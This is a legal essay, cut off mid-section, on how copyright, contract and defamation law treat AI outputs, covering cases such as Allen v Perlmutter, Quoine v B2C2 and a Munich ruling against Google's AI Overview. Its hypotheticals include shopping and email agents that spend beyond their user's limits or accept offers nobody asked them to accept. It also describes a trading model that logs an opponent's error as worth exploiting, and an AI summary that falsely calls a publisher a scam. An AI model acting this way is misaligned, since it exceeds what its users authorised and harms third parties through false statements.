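A prompt is the text that tells an AI system what to produce. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give a user sufficient control over the expression, at least with the technology then generally available. The Office wrote in its announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), that the outputs of generative AI qualify for copyright only where a human "has determined sufficient expressive elements".

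American courts had already considered whether people who instruct others can be authors of the resulting work. In one case, a man assembled a set of maps and told a printer in detail how to combine them. An appeals court held that he could be the author because the printer had only to carry out his directions. In another, a woman told programmers what tasks her company's software should perform and how it should sort data. She was not an author because the programmers decided how to write the software. The U.S. Copyright Office treats prompting like the instructions in the second case.

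It illustrated the point with a picture of a cat in a robe. As Foley & Lardner's *Clarifying the Copyrightability of AI-Assisted Works* explains, the user had not specified the cat's breed, size or pose, or what it wore under the robe, so the system supplied those details. In another example, a user gave the system a hand-made drawing and asked for a photorealistic version. The drawing remained recognisable in the output, so the user's copyright covered the elements that came from it.

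Repeatedly revising a prompt gives the user more pictures to choose from, but no more control over any of them. An article in the National Law Review quotes the Copyright Office's description of this as "re-rolling" the dice.

The Office had applied the same approach in 2023 to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kristina Kashtanova. It first registered the whole book, then learned that the pictures came from Midjourney, a service that generates images from text. It issued a new registration covering the words and the way Kashtanova selected and arranged the pictures, but not the pictures themselves. Another publisher could presumably copy a single panel if it left out the speech bubbles.

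### Six hundred and twenty-four prompts

Jason Allen won first place at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he made with Midjourney. He says he entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned a grid of four images. He eventually picked one, asked for variations on it and accepted one of those, then retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it.

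Allen applied for copyright in the whole picture. The Office was willing to consider registering his own changes if he disclaimed what Midjourney had generated, but he declined, and in September 2024 he sued. His main argument, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, is that using AI is no different from using a camera. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* reports that he relies on *Burrow-Giles* and that the law professor Edward Lee filed a brief supporting him.

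The U.S. Copyright Office agreed with Allen in its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that an author may use a machine and need not make the work by hand. But Sarony had arranged the scene that his camera recorded. The Office argued that Allen was more like a collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one.

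Much of their evidence was about how loosely Midjourney's images matched the prompts. Its user guide recommended short prompts and warned that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. A request for a happy white rabbit with low ears produced four rabbits, several with their ears up, one missing an ear and at least one looking unhappy. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve quite different green jugs.

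The comparison with Sarony is not entirely fair to Allen, since courts later protected the work of people who had arranged nothing, such as Zapruder. Allen also lists "composition" among the subjects of his prompts, and the Office's lawyers treat it as a mere idea, although a photographer's decisions about positioning and lighting count as authorship. If Allen told Midjourney exactly where to put each figure, and it did, he determined part of the picture.

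Nobody can tell whether he did, because he refused to disclose his prompts. His side compared disclosure to explaining a magic trick, which seems far less impressive once people know how it works. He gave only general categories, such as tone, colours and era. It is reasonable for an applicant to keep a professional secret, but not to expect credit for decisions he will not describe.

The Office's case also depends on the technology of 2022. Its lawyers noted that nothing in the record suggests that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney handled the 624th. He could only accept or reject a whole image. Image models released since early 2025 let a user edit a picture step by step in plain English. Someone who tells such a model to move the lamp to the left, turn the dress green and leave everything else alone has far more control than Allen had. After two hundred such instructions,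 the user's control might resemble that of the man with the maps.

The case was still pending on 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of the year. The judge may say less about prompts than the parties would like, because he is reviewing an agency's decision. The Copyright Office argues that he should overturn its factual findings only if they lack substantial evidence, and that Allen could at most win reconsideration of his application.

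### A painter's accidents and a photographer's luck

Allen also argues that artists have always relied on chance. The National Law Review article similarly objects to the Office's remark about dice, since many painters incorporate small random acts on the canvas into the finished work.

In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda*, a 1951 case about engravings of old paintings, Judge Jerome Frank suggested that an engraver who jumped at a clap of thunder and made an unintended line could adopt the line as his own and have copyright in it. He also retold Plutarch's story of a painter who could not get the foam around a horse's mouth right, lost his temper and threw a sponge at the picture, and the splash made perfect foam.

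The Office's lawyers reply that Frank did not need this remark to decide the case, and that it covers only a person's own expression. Nobody becomes the author of someone else's picture by approving it. But the Office had just persuaded an appeals court that a machine cannot be an author, so Midjourney's contribution is no more another person's expression than the thunder was.

The engraver and the painter adopted very little, while Allen adopted nearly everything in the image he accepted from Midjourney. The thunder changed one line in an engraving that the engraver was cutting himself, and the sponge added foam to a horse that the painter had painted.

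Unpredictability therefore does not defeat authorship by itself, and the Office accepts this. It considered Jackson Pollock, who dripped and flung paint onto his canvases. He could not foresee where each drop would land, but he chose the colours, the number of layers and where to add paint, and he applied the paint himself. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* quotes the Office's conclusion that what matters is "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome".

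An outcome can also be predictable without anyone controlling it. Midjourney normally starts each image from random visual noise, but a user can fix the seed, the number that generates the noise. The same prompt then gives nearly the same image every time. A user who did this with the owl jug could predict the second jug from the first, but would have determined no more about it than about the first. The twelve different jugs are therefore weaker evidence than the Office's lawyers suggest. The words "celadon owl pitcher" count against the user because they leave the handle, the eyes and the shade of green open, which would be true even if there were only one jug.

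Photographers rely on luck too. Suppose a photographer outside a cathedral takes a picture just as a gull lands on the bishop's hat. She did not control the gull or the hat, but she chose where to put the camera, what to include in the frame and when to open the shutter. Her copyright covers those choices, which show in the picture. It does not stop another photographer from taking his own picture of a similar event.

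American courts already divide photographs in this way. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), a film company had restaged a photographer's picture of a man giving his daughter a piggyback ride outside a church. An appeals court held that the photographer's copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes, the church or the blue sky behind it. The judges noted that the case did not involve an unusual moment caught by chance, so they did not decide how much protection such a photograph deserves.

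Photography also shows why Allen's 624 prompts do not help him much. A photographer who takes 600 frames and keeps one has copyright in all 600, because her viewpoint and timing show in each of them. Picking the best adds nothing to her claim. Likewise, whether Allen was the author of an image depends on whether a prompt determined enough of it, not on how many times he tried. Allen conceded that choosing a shell on a beach may not make it yours.

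No American court has said how closely a person's choices must determine a work for that person to be its author. If the painter had thrown his sponge at a blank canvas and framed the splash, most lawyers would probably call him its author, although he determined its shape only roughly.

### Proof of the creative process in China

In *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court was more generous to the person who writes the prompts. Li had made a picture of a young woman with the image model Stable Diffusion and posted it online. Liu used it to illustrate a poem, without Li's watermark. The court held that Li was the author because he had chosen and ordered a long list of prompts, including some for things he did not want in the picture, and had adjusted the settings until he was satisfied. It regarded these choices as his intellectual contribution and the model as his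 tool. It ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, roughly $70.

The Beijing judges reasoned more like Brett than like the US Copyright Office. They asked whether a person's choices had shaped the picture as a whole, and did not exclude the details the model supplied.

Later claimants had to prove those choices. A court in Zhangjiagang, in eastern China, rejected a designer's claim to Midjourney pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair because she could not reproduce the pictures or provide the original records of how she had made them. In a decision publicised in September 2025, the Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claimant who offered only an after-the-fact simulation of the process.

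This requirement is sensible because the finished picture does not show how much the user did to make it. Allen might therefore have had trouble in Beijing as well, even though the rule there is more favorable. A prompter who wants copyright in either country would be wise to keep a full record of how they made the picture.

### Phone books and safety data sheets in Australia

People can put effort into an output without it having an author. Telstra, Australia's largest telephone company, sued a rival for copying listings from its directories. Many people had worked on the directories, but a computer system had done most of the work of putting them into their final form. In 2010 the Federal Court held that copyright did not protect the directories, and the appeal judges agreed.

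One of them, Justice Perram, set out the control test. A person who operates a program is the author of its output only if they direct or fashion the material form of the work. Otherwise, he wrote, "a plane with its autopilot engaged is flying itself". One could object that somebody still set the plane's course.

*Acohs v Ucorp*, decided on appeal in 2012, concerned data sheets about hazardous chemicals. Acohs's system assembled each sheet on request from a database and generated the computer code needed to display it. Acohs claimed copyright in that code. Its programmers had written the system but not the code for each sheet, and the staff who typed in the chemical data had written no code. The two groups had not collaborated in the way that joint authorship requires, so the code had no author.

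Division of labour had produced a similar gap for player pianos. In Britain, Acohs would have had a strong claim under section 9(3) because it had arranged for the output to be produced, but Australia has no such provision.

### Inventions that nobody conceived

Thaler also applied in many countries for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, naming another of his AI systems, DABUS, as the inventor. He lost almost everywhere. South Africa, which does not examine the substance of applications, granted him a patent in 2021. An Australian judge ruled in his favour the same year, but an appeal court later reversed the decision.

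The UK Supreme Court rejected Thaler's case in December 2023. Lord Kitchin, who had decided the pool game case as a trial judge, wrote the judgment and held that an inventor must be a natural person. He also found no basis in the patent statute for Thaler's argument that whoever owns a machine owns its inventions, much as a farmer owns his cow's calf. As in the copyright case, Thaler had insisted that he was not the inventor himself, so the court did not have to consider whether he might have been. Germany's highest civil court found a practical solution in 2024, allowing an application that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had used DABUS.

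Under American patent law, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention, meaning the person who formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance applying this rule to AI, which it describes as a tool comparable to laboratory equipment. The office also withdrew earlier guidance that had used the test for joint inventors to decide whether a single person working with an AI system had contributed enough. The joint-inventor test now applies only where several people are involved.

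An inventor can have someone else build the invention, but a picture's author can have someone else make the picture only if that person adds nothing creative. The patent test is stricter about the idea, however. Someone who asks an AI system for a better food container and recognises a good one when it appears has not conceived it. If nobody else has either, the container has no inventor and cannot be validly patented.

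### Three theories of authorship

The legal scholars Ginsburg and Budiardjo argue that an author must both conceive a work and control its execution. Other people or machines may carry out the author's plan, as long as they follow it and make no creative decisions of their own. Ginsburg and Budiardjo accept that some outputs will have no author. This can happen when a user supplies the idea, a developer's program supplies the form, and the user and developer never worked together, which is very nearly what happened in *Acohs*.

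James Grimmelmann argues in *There's No Such Thing as a Computer-Authored Work* (2016) that computer-generated works are not a special category. People used rules and chance to make art long before computers, and a computer only carries out instructions faster. He calls treating the computer as an author "a non-solution to a non-problem", because some person will end up owning the copyright anyway. He thinks lawyers should identify that person by the usual methods.

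Daniel Gervais argues in *The Machine as Author* (2020) that an output has an author only if human choices caused its originality. If the machine made the choices that made the output original, then in his view the causal link between the person and the work is broken, and the output is in the public domain.

All three agree that today's machines are not authors, but they disagree about how a machine's choices affect the claims of the people behind it. Nobody told the system to give the hedgehog a worried expression. For Gervais, this choice counts against the customer because a machine made it. Ginsburg and Budiardjo would add that the developer cannot claim the expression either, because the developer never conceived of a hedgehog. Grimmelmann would say that the machine made no choice, and that it ran a program written by people, using words a person had typed and some randomness.

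Grimmelmann's account suited the programs of 2016 better than it suits current image models. David Jones wrote the rules that placed the balls in his pool game, and could have explained the position of each one. The developer of an image model writes a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model produces plausible pictures, and no one writes a rule about hedgehogs' faces. Calling the machine an author would still solve nothing, but it has become much harder to trace each feature of a picture to some person's decision.

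Gervais avoids that problem by tracing the output back no further than the machine. The sponge is difficult for his view, because a splash also makes the foam distinctive without the painter choosing its shape, and few people would put the painting in the public domain for that reason. He needs to explain why a machine breaks the link between a person and a work when an accident does not. Ginsburg and Budiardjo can explain the sponge more easily, since the painter planned the picture and controlled nearly all of its execution. Their theory also fits most of the decided cases, with *Li v. Liu* as the main exception.

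### How wide the gap is in practice

Leaving a picture without an author is tolerable because the result is that people are free to copy it, which is less serious than leaving an injured person to bear a loss because no one is liable. The U.S. Copyright Office saw no case for creating a new right in outputs that have no author, and most commenters on the question thought existing law was adequate.

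The gap is probably also narrower than the rule suggests. The Wolters Kluwer commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the human-author requirement will have little practical effect, since people can still protect work they make with AI. The Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material by January 2025, and a year later its lawyers put the figure in the thousands. These registrations cover only what a person contributed, but anyone who wants to copy the rest has to work out which parts the person made.

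Denying copyright to outputs that have no author also depends on applicants' honesty. Allen's original application did not mention AI. The U.S. Copyright Office learned that he had used Midjourney because the picture had attracted national media attention. An ordinary picture, such as one on a birthday card, is unlikely to attract that attention.

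## Contracts made by machines: assent given in advance

A contract needs at least two parties who have agreed to it. Suppose a bakery's stock system detects that flour is running low and orders forty sacks from a mill, whose computer accepts the order while the baker and the miller are asleep. Neither person knows that a sale has taken place or at what price. If a contract exists only when two people have considered its terms and agreed to them, there is no contract, and either of them can back out if they dislike the price.

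Judges and legislators have avoided this result by looking for the agreement at an earlier time. The baker agreed when she set up the system to order flour and left it running, and the miller agreed when he connected a computer that accepts orders. Under the programmed-assent test, a machine's message binds the person who put the machine to work to send such messages, even if nobody reviewed the message, and binds no one if there is no such person.

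### A car park and a lapsed insurance policy

The idea predates networked computers. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (1970), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered a case about an automatic car park in London. When Mr Thornton drove up, a light turned from red to green and a machine pushed out a ticket. The ticket referred to conditions displayed inside, one of which excluded the company's liability for injuries to customers. He had an accident when he came back for his car, and the company relied on that condition.

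Lord Denning observed that a customer cannot negotiate with a machine, which "will remain unmoved" if he complains or swears at it. The owner therefore makes the offer beforehand, by holding the machine out as ready for business. The customer accepts by putting in money or, at this car park, by driving up to the entrance. Mr Thornton's contract was complete before he could read the ticket, so the ticket's conditions came too late to bind him. The other two judges put more weight on the company's failure to draw his attention to such an unusual condition.

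The car park company knew what it was offering, but not to whom. The insurer in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, had a stronger case for escaping its contract, because no insurer wants to cover an accident that has already happened. Bockhorst had a car accident after his policy had lapsed. He then paid the premium, and State Farm's computer reinstated the policy from a date before the accident. The company asked the court to declare that it owed nothing. The court held State Farm to the policy, reasoning that a computer works only from the information and directions people give it, so the mistake was the company's own. On this reasoning, a company can assent in advance even to a message that any of its employees would have stopped.

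### Electronic agents

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for American states from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, turned this approach into legislation. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it.

The key provision is section 14, which appears in West Virginia's code as *Automated transaction*. It lets the parties' "electronic agents" form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. It also covers a person who deals with a machine, such as a buyer who clicks a button with reason to know that the click will complete a purchase. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

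The Act defines an "electronic agent" as any program that can start or answer a transaction without a person's review. The name is slightly unfortunate, because the Act does not treat the software as an agent in the legal sense, and the official comments describe it as a tool. The intention that a contract requires comes from the way people program and use the machine. The comments also say that artificial intelligence might one day produce programs that learn from experience and act autonomously, and they leave courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

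The Act offers less help when an order contains an error. A shopper who types 100 instead of 10 can sometimes cancel the order if the website gave her no chance to correct the number and she acts promptly. If her AI agent makes the same error, she probably cannot use this rule, because it covers errors an individual makes while dealing with somebody else's machine. She would then have to rely on the general law of mistake, which developed around people who knew what they were signing.

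### The UNCITRAL Model Law

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, adopted a model statute for automated contracts. This Model Law on Automated Contracting has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with an official guide. According to the guide, the drafters had in mind both AI systems and older programs that follow fixed rules.

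Article 5, like section 14, bars a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no human being reviewed what the system did. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on their own procedure for attributing the system's actions. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, have been drafting standard terms for businesses that use automated contracting. Without an agreed procedure, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if that person does not know about the system's individual operations.

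The guide to Article 7 attributes an action to the person with the strongest link to it, much as Brett compared candidates for authorship of a photograph. The factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the flour, every factor points to the baker. For an online shopping agent, they can point to different people, because one company runs the system and someone else wants the goods. The guide warns against assuming that the operator is the party to the contract, so the shopper will usually be the buyer even though the deployer set most of the agent's permissions.

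The words "for that purpose" matter more as agents become more versatile. Suppose a man asks an AI agent to sort his email. It finds an offer of a second-hand boat for £8,000 and replies that he accepts. He has a fair argument that the message does not bind him, because he asked the agent to sort his email, not to buy things. If he had told it to "deal with" his email, the argument would be much weaker. A person who sets a broader task agrees to more in advance, and people tend to give agents broad tasks because they do not want to think about the details.

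Surprise alone does not prevent attribution. Article 7 expressly rules out that defence, but an optional Article 8 gives the surprised party some protection. The other side cannot rely on the action if two conditions hold:

- The party to whom the action belongs could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

If a hotel's pricing system offers a €300 room for €210, a traveller who books it can keep it even if the manager dislikes the discount. But if the system offers the room for €3, the traveller can hardly claim to have thought the hotel meant that price.

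The first condition could cause trouble with AI systems because they are widely known to make mistakes, so a traveller might argue that the hotel should have expected one. The guide offers an answer by directing courts to the particular action in its circumstances, since a hotel may expect its system to make some mistakes without expecting it to sell a room for the price of a coffee.

Some delegates thought Article 8 was unnecessary or feared it would interfere with their countries' existing rules on mistake. The drafters also considered a general rule on whose state of mind counts when a machine makes a contract, but they dropped it and left the question to judges.

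### Ten bitcoins for one ether

The Singapore Court of Appeal had already faced that question in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. It also placed about 98% of the standing offers that kept the market supplied, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update them in this program, which stopped placing offers. Over the next six days the existing offers to trade ether against bitcoin gradually ran out.

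B2C2, a trading firm, used software that calculated its prices from the twenty best orders on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had foreseen that there might be too few orders to work from, so he had written in a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one ether. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On the night of 19 April, Quoine's system wrongly calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was now B2C2's. In thirteen trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoins. At the going rate, it would have received about 12. The system sold some 3,000 bitcoins in the name of one of the customers, Pulsar, which owned only about 13.5.

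At 6.15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract, relying on a term that made filled orders irreversible.

Quoine had posted a warning on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The judges held that the warning was not part of the contract because Quoine had not given users enough notice of it, roughly the same problem as with the car park's ticket. Quoine therefore relied mainly on the defence of mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. A court may also set a contract aside if the other party did not know of the mistake but ought to have, but only if that party also behaved unconscionably.

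The Singapore Court of Appeal had no doubt that the computers had made contracts. It relied partly on a 2007 English ruling that insurers were bound by policies their software had issued without their knowledge. But when the computers made the trades, nobody at B2C2 knew about them, let alone about a mistake. Read literally, the law of mistake would never apply to a party that used a machine.

### The majority and the dissent

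Four of the five judges looked to the programmer, Boonen, to determine what B2C2 knew and intended. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so his reasons for writing the fallback price were the best evidence. The relevant period ran from when he wrote the program until the computers made the contracts. A trader who discovers a fault in the market after finishing a program, and lets the program run to profit from the fault, therefore cannot plead ignorance.

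The majority asked whether Boonen had known, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his price, and whether he had set out to take advantage of such a trader. They accepted the trial judge's findings that he had not. He wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in unusual markets. He had earlier lowered the fallback from 50 bitcoins to 10, and he thought trades at that price were unlikely. His email did not matter because it showed what he thought after the trades.

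They also doubted that Pulsar had made the right kind of mistake. Pulsar was wrong about how reliably the exchange would work, but not about a term of the contract, since both programs had followed their instructions. Quoine lost the contract claim.

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. His test was what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances, and he found the answer in Boonen's email. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and people who use them do not agree to honour every result of an obvious breakdown. He would have let Quoine cancel because the error came to light quickly and no one claimed that cancelling would harm an innocent third party. That last condition matters in automated markets because assets can be resold before a trade is reversed, as when B2C2's software sold nearly a third of the bitcoins on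 other exchanges before Quoine acted.

The majority thought this approach artificial. The traders had chosen to deal through programs without reserving a right to check the results, and Mance would have given them a final check they had not bargained for. This objection has some force, because traders need to know quickly whether a sale is final, and Quoine could have protected itself with a properly drafted term.

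But Mance has the better argument about knowledge. The majority's test requires the programmer to have foreseen that nobody could accept the price except by mistake. Hardly any programmer will have thought about it that precisely, and one who has can usually name some rare market in which the price would make sense. The rule also gives traders a reason to automate, much as *Cablevision* gave copy shops one. A trader who sees an absurd bid on her screen and accepts it knows that something is wrong, but if she leaves a program running overnight, she can make the same profit without knowing.

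### A programmer who wrote no rule

In *Quoine*, the judges could question Boonen about the number 10 because he had chosen it. The trial judge recognised that the law might have to develop for an artificial intelligence that could "be said to have a mind of its own". The majority also tied their approach to deterministic programs.

Determinism is not quite the right dividing line, however. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on the law of mistake in Singapore, describes a deterministic algorithm as one that gives the same output for the same input by applying pre-programmed rules. These properties usually go together, but not always. A language model can give the same answer every time if its operator turns off the random element, even though nobody wrote a rule for that answer. A simple program might also choose at random between two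 prices that its programmer typed in. The programmer can explain both prices but can't predict which one the program will choose.

The majority's approach requires a person who wrote the rule that set the price. Suppose B2C2 had instead used a trained model, given it an account, and told it to trade profitably and always keep an offer open. The developer's engineers would have chosen the data and the training procedure, but might never have thought about ether. If the model then offered ether at 10 bitcoins, a court could not examine what the programmer had in mind when choosing that price, because no programmer chose it. The defence of mistake would therefore fail every time. Low and Mik, two commentators whom the majority quoted, had warned against giving automated traders this kind of immunity.

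A court could still find evidence of purpose in the instructions. If B2C2 had told the model to look for other traders' errors and exploit them, that instruction would have shown the purpose that the judges could not find in Boonen's code. The majority's time period also remains useful because it includes the knowledge of whoever was running the program. If an employee had seen the exchange emptying and left the model on, B2C2 would have had knowledge in the ordinary way, through its employee.

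The model's records are harder to classify. Many AI systems write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and a log might include a note that a bid looks like an error and is worth taking quickly. If a human employee wrote that in a notebook, a court would usually treat the employee's knowledge as the company's. Here, no one had read the note when the trade took place. Treating it as B2C2's knowledge would require a new rule of attribution and encourage companies to buy systems that record less of their reasoning.

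Mance's test avoids the problem because it does not require anyone to have thought anything in advance. Article 8 of the Model Law mostly avoids it too, because it depends on what the parties could reasonably have expected and known. The programmed-assent test also works for trained models because it depends on B2C2's decision to deploy the system, which is as easy to prove for a trained model as for Boonen's software.

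### Actual and apparent authority

Under the much older law of agency, an agent can make contracts that bind a principal to a third party, within limits. Software cannot be a legal agent, because it cannot consent to the role. But courts could borrow the rules about what an agent may do without accepting that the program is a legal agent.

Actual authority comes from what the principal tells the agent. It includes implied authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the task requires. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a principal asks an agent to send a document overnight for no more than $100. The agent may choose a $95 courier over a $75 one that seems less reliable. An agent who spends $150 exceeds that authority and may have to pay the extra $50.

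Apparent authority comes from what the principal has led the third party to believe. If a company dismisses its purchasing agent but does not tell its suppliers, he may still be able to bind the company to an order, because the suppliers reasonably believe that he speaks for it. An agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have authority, because the belief must result from something the principal did.

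Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to buy a tent for at most $500, and it spends $900 from his account. Under the programmed-assent test, he has probably bought the tent because he used the agent to buy one. Article 8 would not help him unless the shop had reason to know about the error, and $900 is a common enough price for a tent that the purchase would not look like a mistake. Under agency rules, the agent had no actual authority to spend more than $500. But the user had given it his account and payment card, so a court might well find apparent authority and reach the same result.

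The results differ if the agent shows the shop a digital credential that states the $500 limit. The shop cannot then reasonably believe that the agent may spend $900, so there is no apparent authority and no sale unless the user later approves it. Under a simple version of the programmed-assent test, the user might still have to pay. The main benefit of the analogy is that it gives users a reason to state their limits and shops a reason to check them.

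The analogy might even have helped in *Quoine*. Mance wondered whether the exchange could have had ostensible (apparent) authority to sell thousands of bitcoins in Pulsar's name when Pulsar did not own them. He did not pursue the point because the parties had not argued it.

The analogy fails when an agent exceeds its authority and somebody has to pay, because software has no money. The user or the shop bears the loss unless one of them can recover it from the company that supplied the agent.

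That company can consent to act for somebody, even though its software cannot. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites *Mobley v Workday*, in which a federal court in California in 2024 allowed a claim that a company supplying AI software to screen job applicants had acted as an employer's agent. A shopping service could similarly be its customer's agent, with the software as its tool, and would then owe the customer an agent's duties, including loyalty. Most services would presumably try to exclude these duties in their terms of use.

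The two approaches can coexist. UNCITRAL states in its guide that the Model Law is not meant to displace the law of agency, and that the person using a system may be acting for someone else.

### Shopping agents and the sites they visit

A website does not have to deal with a user's agent just because the user has given it permission to act. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon complained that Comet entered accounts without Amazon's permission and disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that a user's assistant has the same rights as the user.

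In March 2026 a federal judge provisionally sided with Amazon, distinguishing the customer's permission from Amazon's, but an appeals court soon put her order on hold. The suit is about access to computers, not contract formation, so a customer might validly buy a kettle through Comet even if Perplexity had no right to access the account.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July 2026, would give users a "right of delegation", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Large platforms would have to let registered AI agents shop and manage accounts on the same terms as users. However, the platforms would provide a separate access point for agents, and the bill does not address agents like Comet that control the user's own browser.

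The bill would also impose duties on the agents and, in effect, on the companies that provide them. Agency law cannot easily impose such duties on software. *AI AGENT Act*, a summary of the June draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, includes a duty of loyalty to the user, which would presumably stop an agent from favouring a seller because of a deal with its deployer. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, users could not waive these duties, so a provider could not remove them in its terms of use.

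But the bill does not determine when an agent binds its user to a contract, or who bears the loss when the agent exceeds its instructions. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected.

The bill's technical provisions may be more useful here than its duties. They call for standards that would let an agent prove what its user has authorised it to do. *Law at the Speed of AI* cautions that technical authorisation does not establish legal authority. A credential that only lets an agent into a booking system would not settle the dispute. A credential that showed the hotel a limit of $300 a night might settle it, because the hotel could not then reasonably believe that the agent was free to spend more. If the user set no limit and asked only for a good hotel, he will probably have to pay for the one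 the agent booked.

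## Statements a company makes its own: false text written by AI

A bakery that lets a computer order its flour is bound by the order because it agreed in advance to deal through the computer. False statements need a different rule, because the person they hurt usually has not agreed to anything. If a search engine shows the public a false statement that a publisher cheats its customers, the publisher may never have dealt with the search company.

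Defamation law already distinguished between people who publish words and people who only carry them. In *Emmens v Pottle* (1885), newsagents had sold a paper containing a libel, and a jury found that they neither knew about the libel nor had reason to suspect it. In the English Court of Appeal, Lord Esher, the Master of the Rolls, held that the newsagents had not published the libel. Lord Justice Bowen remarked that "a newspaper is not like a fire", so a man may carry one about without expecting it to hurt anybody. The victim could still sue the people who had written and printed the libel.

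A sentence from a chatbot may have no earlier writer, unlike the text a newsagent sells. Under the own-statement test, a company is responsible for machine-written text as its own speech if its system composed the text rather than passing it on. If the system only passed on someone else's words, the writer is responsible for them, and the company is responsible at most for failing to act once it knows about them. German courts have developed this test in the most detail.

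### Making someone else's words one's own

In Germany, the victim of a false statement can ask a court to stop a *Störer*, or interferer, even if the interferer was not at fault. A direct interferer causes the harm by its own conduct, while an indirect interferer contributes to harm someone else causes. An indirect interferer has to act only if it has a duty to check, which usually begins when the victim complains.

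A website can become a direct interferer by making a user's words its own, which German lawyers call *Zu-eigen-Machen*. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH) applied this idea to a hospital review site in *Störerhaftung des Betreibers eines Bewertungsportals* (2017). A site makes a statement its own if, to a reasonable average user, it visibly takes responsibility for the content. After a clinic complained about a patient's review, the site rewrote parts of it without asking the patient, and so decided what the published version would say.

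### Search suggestions and search results

In May 2010 the founder of a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics discovered that Google suggested adding "Scientology" or "fraud" when he typed his name into the search box. He said he had nothing to do with either. The courts in Cologne dismissed his claim because they thought a suggestion meant only that other people had searched for those words, which was true.

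The BGH disagreed in *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013). The court reasoned that Google suggests frequent word combinations because it expects them to be useful, and that users expect the words to be related. An ordinary user would therefore conclude that the man had some factual connection to fraud.

The BGH also held that the suggestions were Google's own content, because Google's program, not a third party, had evaluated other people's searches and combined the words. WILMap's *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*, an entry in a Stanford database of such cases, therefore describes Google as a creator of content rather than an intermediary.

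Even so, Google was not automatically liable. Writing the software was a lawful business activity, and harmful combinations arose only because of what users typed. The BGH could therefore blame Google only for failing to prevent them, and it held that the duty to check begins when Google learns of the infringement. It sent the case back to Cologne to apply this rule. The court thus treated whether a text is a company's own as a separate question from when the company is liable for it.

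Five years later, the BGH (2018) ruled on ordinary search results. The claimants wanted Google to stop listing web pages that attacked them and to filter out new ones. The BGH reasoned that people could hardly use the internet without search engines, and that a search company has no contact with the writers of the pages it lists and so cannot investigate what they wrote. Google therefore had to act only after a specific complaint about an infringement that was obvious at first glance.

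### A publisher and a scam

On 20 January 2026 somebody searched Google for "Verlagshaus24", a Munich publisher's online shop, and *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam". Google's autocomplete had suggested the second word. Google's AI Overview, a summary that a generative model writes in response to a search, began with "Yes". It then attributed dubious business practices and subscription traps to the publisher and advised customers not to pay unjustified demands. The model had apparently confused the publisher with other companies.

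The publisher and a subsidiary sent Google a lawyer's letter on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address, so they complained again through its online form. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text. Google asked for more information two weeks later. Later overviews instead contained a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

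On 28 May, LG München I (2026) granted a preliminary injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court held that Google was a direct interferer and gave three main reasons.

The first reason is that the overview answered in its own words and structure. It began with "Yes", which a list of links does not do, and it was organised into a summary, a list of warning signs and some advice, unlike any of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI system and only Google could influence its algorithms, so it had to accept the results as its own. Taken alone, this reason would cover almost any summary, including one faithful to its sources.

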